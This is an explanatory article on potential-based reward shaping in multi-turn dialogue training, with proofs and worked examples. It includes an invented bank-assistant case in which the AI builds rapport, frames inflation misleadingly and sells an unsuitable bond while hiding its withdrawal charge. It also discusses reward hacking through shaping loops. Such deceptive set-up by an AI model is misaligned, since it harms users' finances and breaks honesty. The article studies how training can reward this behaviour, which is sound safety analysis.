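# Potential-based reward shaping in dialogue training, and whether per-turn rewards can pay for deceptive set-up

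## What is reward shaping, and why reward a conversation before it ends?

Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards along the way to a goal. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A designer usually starts with one reward that defines the task, such as a point for reaching a goal, and adds the smaller ones because the first may come late and rarely. The name comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot by feeding them first for turning slightly towards it, then for moving closer, and finally only when the beak touched it.

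A well-known hazard of the technique is that a learner can collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their result now matters for language models because developers train them on whole conversations, and several recent methods add rewards for single replies before the conversation ends.

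### A conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the learner got there.

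*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) fits conversation into this scheme. The state is the full transcript so far, and the action is the model's next complete reply. The user then answers, and the next state is the transcript with both messages added. The same reply can lead to different states because the model does not control what the user writes. When the conversation stops, perhaps because the user has bought something or has nothing more to ask, the process enters a terminal state that it never leaves.

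The rule by which the model chooses its next reply, given the conversation so far, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards in one conversation, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount γ (gamma). If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow the first three replies, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after the tenth reply adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return measured from the first reply. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full however late it comes, which works as long as every conversation is sure to end. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the model has no incentive to plan.

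The value of a state is the average return a policy gets from that state onwards. The Q-value of a reply is the average return if the model gives that reply in the current state and follows its policy afterwards. A good opening question may receive no reward itself and still have a high Q-value, because it makes better answers possible later.

This kind of training needs many conversations, and real users are seldom available during training, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains a user simulator, freezes it, samples a group of complete conversations for each task, and trains the agent on the resulting task rewards. Jiang and colleagues instead propose deploying the current policy, logging a batch of real conversations with their outcomes, retraining on that batch, and deploying again.

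### Where the reward comes from

Nobody has a formula for a good reply, so developers usually derive the reward from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, to the raters' choices. They commonly assume that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with high scores. Some developers replace the human raters with another model that follows written principles.

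According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), this approach had its early successes with single replies, and researchers later extended it to entire conversations. In the single-reply version, each prompt and its reply form a complete episode, so the reward reflects the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation only to the extent that a rater guesses at it.

Shani, Rosenberg, Cassel and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters cannot judge a single turn well without seeing the rest of the conversation. An assistant should normally answer a user's question directly. When it lacks the information to answer well, asking the user a question may be better, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reply and how the assistant uses it. Their other example is a seller who opens with too high a price. The move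 looks bad on its own, but it may be a sensible part of a strategy for raising the final price.

They therefore ask for a comparison between two complete conversations that began in the same way. Their algorithm estimates how each reply affected the chance of winning that comparison, so an early reply can gain credit for what happened many turns later. In a test where a model taught a simulated student, the versions trained on whole conversations clearly outperformed those trained reply by reply. The trained model, T5, was far less capable than present assistants, and the criterion was a written definition of effective learning, so the result is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the gain elsewhere.

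Shani and colleagues rightly present this as a gain in planning. But the training method credits an early reply for making a later one more rewarding, whether the later reply helps the user or takes advantage of her.

### One score after ten turns

Suppose a model gives ten replies in a conversation, which then receives a single score of 0.8 at the end. We can't tell from the score whether the third reply made the conversation much better or much worse. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

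Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, illustrates the difficulty. It samples several conversations for the same task and compares each final score with the group's average. It then makes every reply in a conversation more likely if the conversation beat the average, and less likely if it fell short. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then acts correctly dozens of times, yet the correct actions receive the same penalty as the error. Over enough conversations, misplaced rewards and penalties should average out, because useful replies appear more often in successful conversations. But generating conversations takes a lot of compute, and the signal for any one reply gets weaker as the number of turns grows.

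Trainers could instead compare several replies at the same point in the same conversation. According to *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, they rarely do this at every turn because each reply starts a separate conversation. The user answers each reply differently, and the conversation branches again at the next turn. With four replies at each of ten turns, there are 4¹⁰ possible conversations, a little over a million. Trainers can avoid this branching by using a second network to estimate the value of each state, but its errors can accumulate over a long conversation.

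A less demanding remedy is a per-turn reward, which is any reward given for a single reply before the conversation ends. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulator plays an upset user and updates the user's emotional state after every reply. Training then rewards each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage, however the conversation ends. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), sales agents receive turn-level rewards based on repetition, length, style and tone, as well as a reward for the whole session. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits each of the agent's replies based on the user's next reaction.

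Each of these designs adds something to a base reward, which is meant to define the task and usually arrives at the end of the conversation. An addition meant to guide learning is called a shaping reward. It gives the trainer a signal about the fourth reply at the fourth turn instead of at the end. But the policy then learns to increase the sum of the two rewards, and the policy that is best for the sum may not be best for the base reward.

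### The bicycle that drove in circles

The standard illustration of this difficulty is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance the bicycle while driving it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

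Klassen (2016) works through the case with numbers in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues. There are four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. The step into the goal has a reward of 100, every other step has a reward of -1, and there is no discount. Stepping forward and then back gives a total of -2, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If every step toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, for a total of 1. Each repetition adds another 1, and the rider can still collect the 100 afterward, so going straight to the goal is never better than going back and forth once more first.

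Subtracting 3 for each step back, to match the bonus for each step forward, removes the problem. A step forward and a step back then earn a total reward of −2, as they did without the bonus. Ng and colleagues generalised this repair by proving that a shaping reward is safe for every task if it equals the change in some score of the state, which they called a potential.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) repeats another example from the 1999 paper, in which a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. The same problem can arise in conversation. If an assistant is rewarded whenever the user's mood improves but isn't penalized when it worsens, it gets more reward by irritating the user and then soothing her than by keeping her content throughout.

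### Two conversations with the same opening

A conversation going round in circles can be seen in the transcript, but another possible failure is harder to see because the turns that earn the extra reward look exactly like good turns.

Rapport is the trust and goodwill that a user develops towards an assistant over several turns. It often helps the user, because people who trust an adviser tell them more about what they need. A misleading framing is a choice or arrangement of statements that gives the listener a false picture, even if each statement is true. A deceptive set-up is a turn in which the assistant raises trust or plants a misleading picture, which it then exploits in a later turn in a way that harms the user.

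In an invented example, a bank runs an assistant that advises on savings. A customer writes that she has £20,000 in a current account that pays no interest, and asks what to do with it. The assistant asks what the money is for and when she might need it. She says it is for the deposit on a flat, in about two years, and adds that an adviser once sold her something unsuitable. The assistant replies that caution makes sense after that. It also mentions that, with prices rising by 3% a year, her money will lose nearly £600 of its buying power in the first year if she leaves it where it is. She thanks the assistant and asks what it recommends.

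In the honest version, the assistant recommends an easy-access account at 4%. It mentions that the bank also sells a five-year bond at 5%, but says the bond would not suit her because withdrawing early costs 10% of the balance. After two years in the easy-access account, she has £21,632.

The exploitative version is word for word the same until she asks for a recommendation. The assistant then recommends the five-year bond as the product for careful savers who want to protect their deposit from inflation, and does not mention the charge. She buys it. Two years later, when the bond is worth £22,050, she withdraws the money for the flat, and the charge leaves her with £19,845. That is less than she put in, and £1,787 less than the easy-access account would have given her.

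The sympathetic remark about caution builds rapport in both versions. In one of them it makes good advice easier to accept, and in the other it makes the customer less likely to ask about charges. The sentence about inflation is accurate in both as well. Followed by an account of the bond's charge, it is a reason not to leave the money idle. Followed by the sales pitch, it makes inflation look like the only way she could lose money. Whether these opening turns are a deceptive set-up therefore depends on what the policy does afterwards. (The definition leaves open whether the model has anything like an intention to deceive. It concerns only how the turns work together.)

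The two conversations are identical through the second reply, so a per-turn reward computed from the transcript at that point must be the same in both. If the trainer rewards rapport there, the honest adviser and the exploitative one get the same reward. Any difference in return has to come from the later turns or from the score at the end.

Much then depends on the base reward. If the bank rewards sales of the bond, exploitation may earn more reward than honesty even without shaping. Similar rewards are fairly common in research. One of the test environments that Shani and colleagues used has a car dealer trying to maximise the sale price, and Jiang and colleagues list purchases among the outcomes that a conversational agent might pursue. If the base reward instead accurately measures whether the product suited the customer, training on that reward alone favours the honest ending. The bank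 might still add a reward for rapport at every turn, just to speed up learning. Could that addition make deceptive set-up the best policy where the base reward alone would not, and which ways of rewarding single turns rule this out?

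## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

The bank can reward rapport at every turn without making deceptive set-up the best policy, as long as each bonus equals the change in a potential and the base reward already favours the honest ending. This follows from a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, who also proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task.

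### The theorem and its conditions

Take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a base reward R and a discount γ. The base reward for a move may depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A designer adds a shaping reward F to R and changes nothing else. The shaping is potential-based if some function Φ assigns one number to each state so that every move earns

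F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If F has this form, R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies. This is the sufficiency half of the theorem, and it holds for every base reward and every set of transition probabilities. The necessity half is that if F does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and some base reward for which the policies that are optimal for R + F are not optimal for R. Ng and colleagues add that, under further assumptions about the process, other bonuses can also leave the optimal policies unchanged.

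Φ can be any function of the state, so even randomly chosen values leave the best policy unchanged. But Φ must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, though later work relaxes both conditions. The formula must also use the same γ as the return. Klassen adds that when γ = 1, the terminal state must yield no further reward and every policy must reach it with probability 1. In a conversation that stops after a number of turns, the potential at the end must also be zero.

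### Why the added rewards cancel

One proof simply adds up the shaping rewards. Call the states of a conversation s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the shaping rewards for the first three replies are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. After T replies, in the same way, the total is

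γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the process goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the conversation ends, the first term is zero as long as the final state has zero potential. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the conversation started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

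This holds for every conversation, so it also holds on average over the user's unpredictable replies. In the savings example, a potential that tracks rapport would add reward for the sympathetic opening and subtract it by the end, whether the assistant recommended the easy-access account or the bond.

A second proof, which Klassen sets out, looks at a single choice. Write Q*(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s when the policy is optimal from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states:

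Q*(s, a) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms in the bracket are now the shaped reward R + F. The whole line is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in the place of the Q-value. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are

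Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, Φ(s). Whichever reply was best before is still best, and by the same margin.

Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. This matters because training rarely finds the optimal policy. If a policy's shaped return is 0.5 below its maximum, its base return is also 0.5 below its maximum.

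### A worked example with three states

Suppose an assistant can be in three situations: the user's need is unclear, the need is clear, or the conversation has ended. While the need is unclear, the assistant can ask a question, which makes the need clear, or guess an answer, which ends the conversation with a base reward of 5. Once the need is clear, the assistant can answer, which ends the conversation with a base reward of 10, or digress, which makes the need unclear again. Asking and digressing earn no base reward, and γ is 0.9.

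The best policy is to ask and then answer, because asking has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and guessing has a Q-value of 5. The designer now sets Φ to 6 when the need is clear and to 0 in the other two states. Moving from unclear to clear adds 0.9 × 6 − 0 = 5.4 to the reward, and every move out of the clear state subtracts 6.

| State | Reply | Base reward | Shaping reward | Q-value without shaping | Q-value with shaping |
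|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need unclear | Ask | 0 | 5.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Need unclear | Guess | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Need clear | Answer | 10 | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Need clear | Digress | 0 | −6 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

With shaping, asking is worth 5.4 immediately plus 0.9 × 4 for what follows, a total of 9, the same as before. In the clear state, shaping lowers the value of both replies by 6, so answering still leads by 1.9.

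An assistant that asks a question, then digresses and returns to its starting state, receives a shaping reward of 5.4 for the question and a penalty of 6 for the digression. The penalty comes one turn later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the loop's total is zero. If the designer left γ out of the shaping formula, the reward for the question would be 6 but the penalty would still be discounted to 5.4, so each loop would add 0.6.

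The loop earns no net shaping reward here because its starting state has a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theorem does not guarantee this for every loop. Suppose the designer lowers both potentials by 10, to −10 for unclear and −4 for clear, and leaves the end potential at zero. Asking now earns 0.9 × (−4) + 10 = 6.4, and digressing on the next turn earns −5, which is discounted to −4.5, so one loop earns 6.4 − 4.5 = 1.9. But looping does not increase the assistant's total shaping reward. If it asks and then answers, it collects 6.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 10. If it loops first, it collects 1.9 and then the same 10 two turns later, discounted to 8.1, which again totals 10. An assistant that loops forever also collects 10 in total, but it never earns the base reward.

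### What necessity proves, and what it leaves open

If a bonus is not potential-based, it changes the best policy for some base reward, and an example with three states is enough to show this. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) follows the original proof by Ng and colleagues and uses this example to extend the theorem from one learner to several. From the first state, the learner can go to the end directly or through a middle state. Let Δ be the discounted bonus for the detour minus the bonus for the direct route. For a potential-based bonus, Δ is always zero because the total depends only on where the route begins and ends.

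If Δ is not zero, the bonus changes the best policy when the direct route has a base reward of Δ/2 and the detour has none. For example, if the detour has a bonus of 2 and the direct route has none, then Δ = 2 and the direct route's base reward is 1. The direct route is better on the base reward alone, by 1 to 0, but the detour is better with the bonus, by 2 to 1. If Δ is negative, the detour is best on the base reward and the direct route is best with the bonus. If the bonus differs between two actions with the same result, the counterexample is simpler, because it only needs a small base reward for the action with the smaller bonus.

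The base reward in this proof was chosen to fit the bonus. Necessity therefore means that no other form of bonus is safe for every task, though a particular bonus may do no harm in a particular task. Both outcomes are possible for the assistant with three states. Suppose it gets a bonus of 1 whenever it makes the need clear, and no penalty for digressing. Digressing in order to ask again is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9, which is less than the 10 for answering, so the best policy is unchanged. If the bonus is 5.4, still with no penalty, digressing to ask once more is worth 0.9 × (5.4 + 9) = 12.96, and the best policy is to ask and digress forever. The best policy changes when the bonus exceeds about 2.1.

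The designer could work out that limit only because every reward and transition in the example is known. In a real conversation, nobody knows how users will respond to each reply, and the policy that the limit protects is the one that training is supposed to find. A potential-based reward is more practical because its formula ensures that the best policy stays the same, and the designer can rely on this without knowing anything about the task.

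Researchers have since found other bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged under extra conditions. Most are curiosity bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar states. In Generalized Reward Matching, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the learner may receive any bonus as long as later penalties fully cancel it, after discounting, before the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 at the second turn requires a penalty of about 1.37 at the fifth. The bonus and penalties then add a discounted total of zero to every policy's return, which generalizes the telescoping argument.

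Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping drops the requirement that the bonus cancel. It estimates the value of each action under the base reward and adjusts the bonus wherever it would change which action is best. Bahrpeyma reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare, this method kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus, while earlier potential-style corrections did no better than training without the bonus. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same assumes that training settles on stable policies, and in practice the corrections depend on the learner's own estimates.

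### Shaping as a head start

A potential-based reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so any benefit must come from how the learner reaches the best one. Wiewiora (2003) analysed its effect on Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap that this shift covers.

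Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. When both go through the same experience, their estimates change by the same amount. For the shaped learner the error in the old estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's best estimate in the next state already includes Φ(s′), and its old estimate includes Φ(s), so the five terms are the same. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). If both learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, they choose each action with the same probability.

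Suppose, for example, that the assistant with three states starts with all estimates at zero, has a learning rate of one half, and tries each reply to an unclear need once. Without shaping, its estimate for asking is still 0 and its estimate for guessing is 2.5, so if it picks the highest estimate, it will guess again. It discovers that asking is better only if it sometimes tries the reply with the lower estimate. With a potential of 6 for a clear need, the estimate for asking is 2.7 after one trial and the estimate for guessing is 2.5, so the assistant prefers asking before it has ever earned the reward of 10. An unshaped assistant whose estimates for both replies in the clear state start at 6 also moves its estimate for asking to 2.7.

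The potential raises all the estimates in a state equally, so it favours no reply until the learner has tried one and seen where it leads. A poor potential works the same way. If it is −6 for a clear need, the estimate for asking drops to −2.7 after one trial and the assistant avoids asking. Q-learning still reaches the right answer eventually if it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably, but this can take a long time. Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are below the true ones, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are above the true ones and each action in a given state always has the same outcome, the time grows only polynomially.

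An ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state. Lu and colleagues show that the assistant could then identify the best action from the immediate shaped reward, without looking ahead. In the example, the optimal values are 9 for the unclear state and 10 for the clear one, so asking and answering each earn a shaped reward of 0, while guessing earns −4 and digressing earns −1.9. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train anything, so in practice the potential has to be a guess at them.

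Klassen describes two such guesses from the experiments of Ng and colleagues. In the first, the learner crosses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8, or otherwise in a random one. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward still to come. In the second, the learner had to collect flags in order before reaching the goal, and they based the potential on the number of subgoals it had reached. A dialogue designer could similarly base the potential on the number of facts the assistant has established about the user.

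The equivalence with initial values covers fewer learners than the theorem does. Wiewiora proves it for Q-learning with a table and a fixed potential, and states that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which also update each estimate from the next one, with or without eligibility traces (which spread an update over earlier moves). The learner must choose actions by the differences between Q-values, not their absolute size. The usual rules meet this condition, including greedy (take the action with the highest estimate), ε-greedy (do the same except for an occasional random choice) and softmax (give each action a probability that rises with its estimate). Wiewiora leaves open whether the equivalence holds for continuous states, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks.

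Large language models fall outside the result, because no table could hold a value for every possible reply to every possible transcript. The effect of shaping on them depends on how the training algorithm uses the intermediate rewards. With GRPO, shaping may have no effect. Suppose a trainer adds potential-based rewards with a zero end potential to each conversation's total, which GRPO credits equally to every reply. Every conversation in a group starts from the same state, so every total changes by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes the change. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits each reply separately.

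With neural networks, even changes that should make no difference can affect learning. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved the effect of shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised setting the constant changes every return by the same amount. The theorem is about which policies are optimal, so testing is still needed to find out whether a given network learns them, and how soon.

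### Potentials for single replies

A trainer may want to recommend a particular reply and not just a kind of situation. Wiewiora et al. (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. In their look-ahead method, which *Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) also uses, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

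where a′ is the action that the learner takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but the Q-value of each action now falls by Φ(s, a), and that amount can differ between actions in the same state. Suppose the designer wants to recommend the question and sets its potential to 6, with zero for all other replies. The shaped Q-value of asking falls from 9 to 3, while guessing stays at 5. A learner that picks the higher number would guess, which is the opposite of the advice.

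To fix this, the learner adds the potential back when choosing an action. It picks the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which equals the original Q-value, so asking again leads by 9 to 5. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) uses this step to recover the original task's optimal greedy policy from the shaped values. A trainer who scores single replies and omits this step does not have the guarantee, even if the shaping reward has the right formula.

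### Potentials that change during training

A reward model that scores the state of a conversation may itself be retrained while the assistant learns, so that the same transcript has one potential on Monday and another on Friday. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is harmless if the trainer gets the timing right. The shaping reward must use each state's potential as it stood when the learner arrived there:

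F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. Each later potential is still added once and subtracted once, so the total is minus the potential of the first state at the start. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge, although other researchers had assumed that it must do so before the learner can. They also demonstrated the result with random potentials that never converged.

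Shaping rewards fail to cancel if a state's potential changes between the reward for entering it and the deduction for leaving it. Suppose the assistant makes the need clear while that state has a potential of 6, and receives 5.4 after discounting by 0.9. The designer then lowers the potential to 4 before the next reply. If the assistant digresses, the deduction must still be 6 before discounting. A deduction of 4 would leave the assistant with 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8 for returning to where it started. Bahrpeyma describes the same error in systems that store old conversations and later recompute only part of each shaping reward. Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids the error, though the shaped task then changes slightly after every update.

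If the potentials change during training, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial values, because values set at the start cannot include later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that a shaped learner and one given initial values may then explore differently for a while, although both converge on an optimal policy under the standard conditions.

Potentials that depend on actions can also change during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method that learns a potential from an arbitrary advice reward by training a second value function on the negative of that reward. The correction made when choosing an action must then use the current potential. If the potential starts at zero, the correction is unnecessary only until the potential changes.

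### Which reward changes preserve which policies

Necessity in the 1999 theorem concerns bonuses that must be safe in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which changes to a reward keep the optimal policies in one given environment, and found an exact answer. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

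average of [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value. For a potential-based reward it is the old optimal value minus Φ. For the assistant that earns 1 for every clarified need and pays nothing for digressing, Ψ is 10 in both states, and the condition holds. With a payment of 5.4, no function satisfies it. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also passes the test.

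This condition covers a much larger class of rewards than the potential-based ones, but a designer can seldom use it, because checking it requires knowing which actions are already optimal and the probabilities of what happens next.

Skalse and colleagues also consider policies that choose at random, with higher probabilities for better actions, which is closer to how a language model picks its replies. For a softmax policy based on the optimal Q-values, the only safe changes are potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average, because the policy depends on how far apart the Q-values are and not only on their order. Without shaping, asking has a Q-value of 9 and guessing has 5, so a softmax policy with its scale set to 1 asks about 98.2% of the time. The bonus of 1 widens the gap to 5 points and raises this to about 99.3%.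 Shaping with the potential of 6 leaves it at 98.2%. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies trained with an added reward for randomness. Any other lasting bonus changes how often such a model gives each reply, even where the best reply stays the same.

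## What does the guarantee require in a conversation?

Because conversations end, the guarantee depends on the potential of the final state. Over T replies, the shaping rewards add γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The model can't influence Φ(s₀), but it can influence how the conversation ends, so the first term rewards it for reaching a final state with a high potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this extra reward can change the best policy, and that setting the final state's potential to zero removes the extra reward.

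In his example, a learner chooses between two final states. One has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first gives a reward of 100 + 10γ and the second gives 1,000γ, so the learner prefers the state with no base reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Suppose the bank's potential is a rapport score between 0 and 1, and γ is 1. A customer who hears about the withdrawal charge ends the conversation at 0.7, while one who hears only the sales pitch ends it at 0.9, because she doesn't learn about the charge until two years later, when her trust is no longer scored. If the trainer leaves these end potentials in place, shaping adds 0.2 more reward for exploiting her. Exploitation is then the best policy unless the base reward favours the honest ending by at least 0.2.

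With a zero end potential, the last reply has a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels what the earlier rewards had built up. Omitting the last reply's shaping reward, as Grześ proposed in earlier work, only moves the problem back by one state, because the total then contains γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) instead.

This deduction can lead a learner to treat a good final reply as bad if it has not yet learned what produced the earlier rewards. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train simulated robots with a potential learned from a model's comparisons of images. They set the end potential to zero and keep every other potential below 0.9. The base reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the total reward for that final step stays above 0.1.

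### Conversations cut off by a turn limit

A trainer may stop every simulated conversation after ten replies, whether or not the user has finished. In Grześ's sum, the state at the cut-off counts as an end state, so its potential must be zero. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in a conversation that continues past it, because Devlin and Kudenko's result allows potentials to change.

A programmer could easily get this wrong by setting the potential to zero when the user says goodbye but not when the limit stops the conversation. With γ = 1, the model would then keep 0.9 in shaping reward from a conversation that reaches the limit with a rapport of 0.9, but none from one that ends with a goodbye. The model would gain by keeping the user talking until the limit.

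The trainer may not want the limit to count as a real ending, since users outside training won't face it. The algorithm can then add an estimate of the return the conversation would have earned had it continued, and the potential at the cut-off should stay as it is. The shaped value of the state at the cut-off is lower than its base value by Φ(s_T), so the estimate cancels the leftover term to the extent that it is accurate.

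### When the state is the whole transcript

The potential-based form ordinarily excludes many bonuses, because different routes can lead to the same state. In the three-state example, no potential gives a bonus of 1 for making the need clear and 0 for everything else. Guessing and answering both lead to the end state with a bonus of 0, so the unclear and clear states must have the same potential. Digressing also has a bonus of 0, so that shared potential must be zero when γ is 0.9. The bonus for asking would then be 0 instead of the required 1.

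In dialogue training the state is usually the whole transcript, as in *Turn-PPO* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025). The theorem still applies, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats its proof for potentials that depend on every state visited so far. But a transcript only grows, so only one path leads to each state. If the assistant asks a question, digresses and asks it again, the conversation is in a different state than if it had asked once.

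The next step is derived here from the shaping formula and does not come from a paper. Take any per-turn bonus, and let b be its value for the current reply. Set the potential of the opening state to zero, and after each reply set

Φ(next) = (Φ(now) + b) / γ

Then γΦ(next) − Φ(now) = b. Since only one path leads to each transcript, the rule gives each state a single value. Every per-turn bonus is therefore a potential difference, even a bonus for flattery or for mentioning the bank's bond.

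For example, suppose each of three replies earns a bonus of 0.2, with γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of zero. Each new potential is the sum of the previous potential and the new bonus, divided by γ, so the potentials after the three replies are 0.222, 0.469 and 0.743. Discounting the last one gives 0.9³ × 0.743 = 0.542, the discounted total of the three bonuses. The potential-based form alone does not rule out any bonus. These bonuses are ruled out because the end potential is 0.743 when it should be zero. To make it zero, the trainer would have to replace the third bonus with a penalty of 0.469, which, after discounting, would cancel the first two.

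A trainer can therefore test a bonus without looking for a potential, by checking whether **the discounted total bonus is the same for every complete conversation from a given start**. If it is, the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's return. If two complete conversations from that start have different totals, the bonus changes the best policy for some combination of users and base reward. Lu and colleagues' example of the direct route and the detour shows why.

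Conversations with different opening messages may have different totals, because the user writes the opening. For a known population of users, the test is stricter than necessary, because only the average total has to be the same for every policy. A bonus that depends on which city the user lives in therefore does no harm. But a trainer who relies on such averages has to know how users respond.

If conversations never ended, limiting the size of the potential would serve the same purpose as requiring it to end at zero. The constructed potential equals the total discounted bonus so far divided by γᵗ, so it grows without limit unless that total returns to zero. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that shaping over a learner's interaction history preserves the best way of learning an unknown task if and only if it is potential-based. The "only if" excludes nothing unless the potentials have some such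 limit or end at zero.

Researchers had a related difficulty when converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way in 2015 to convert any reward that depends only on the current step, using potentials over states, actions and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the converted reward can still change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* adds that the first action stays optimal but later ones may not. Behboudian and colleagues' remedy reduces the weight of the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, leaving only the base reward.

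### Hidden states of the user

A transcript contains only signs of the user's trust, mood and real needs. Researchers call this kind of task a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The learner can still form a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed. An adviser might put the chance that the customer needs her money within two years at 40% before asking, and at 95% after she mentions the flat.

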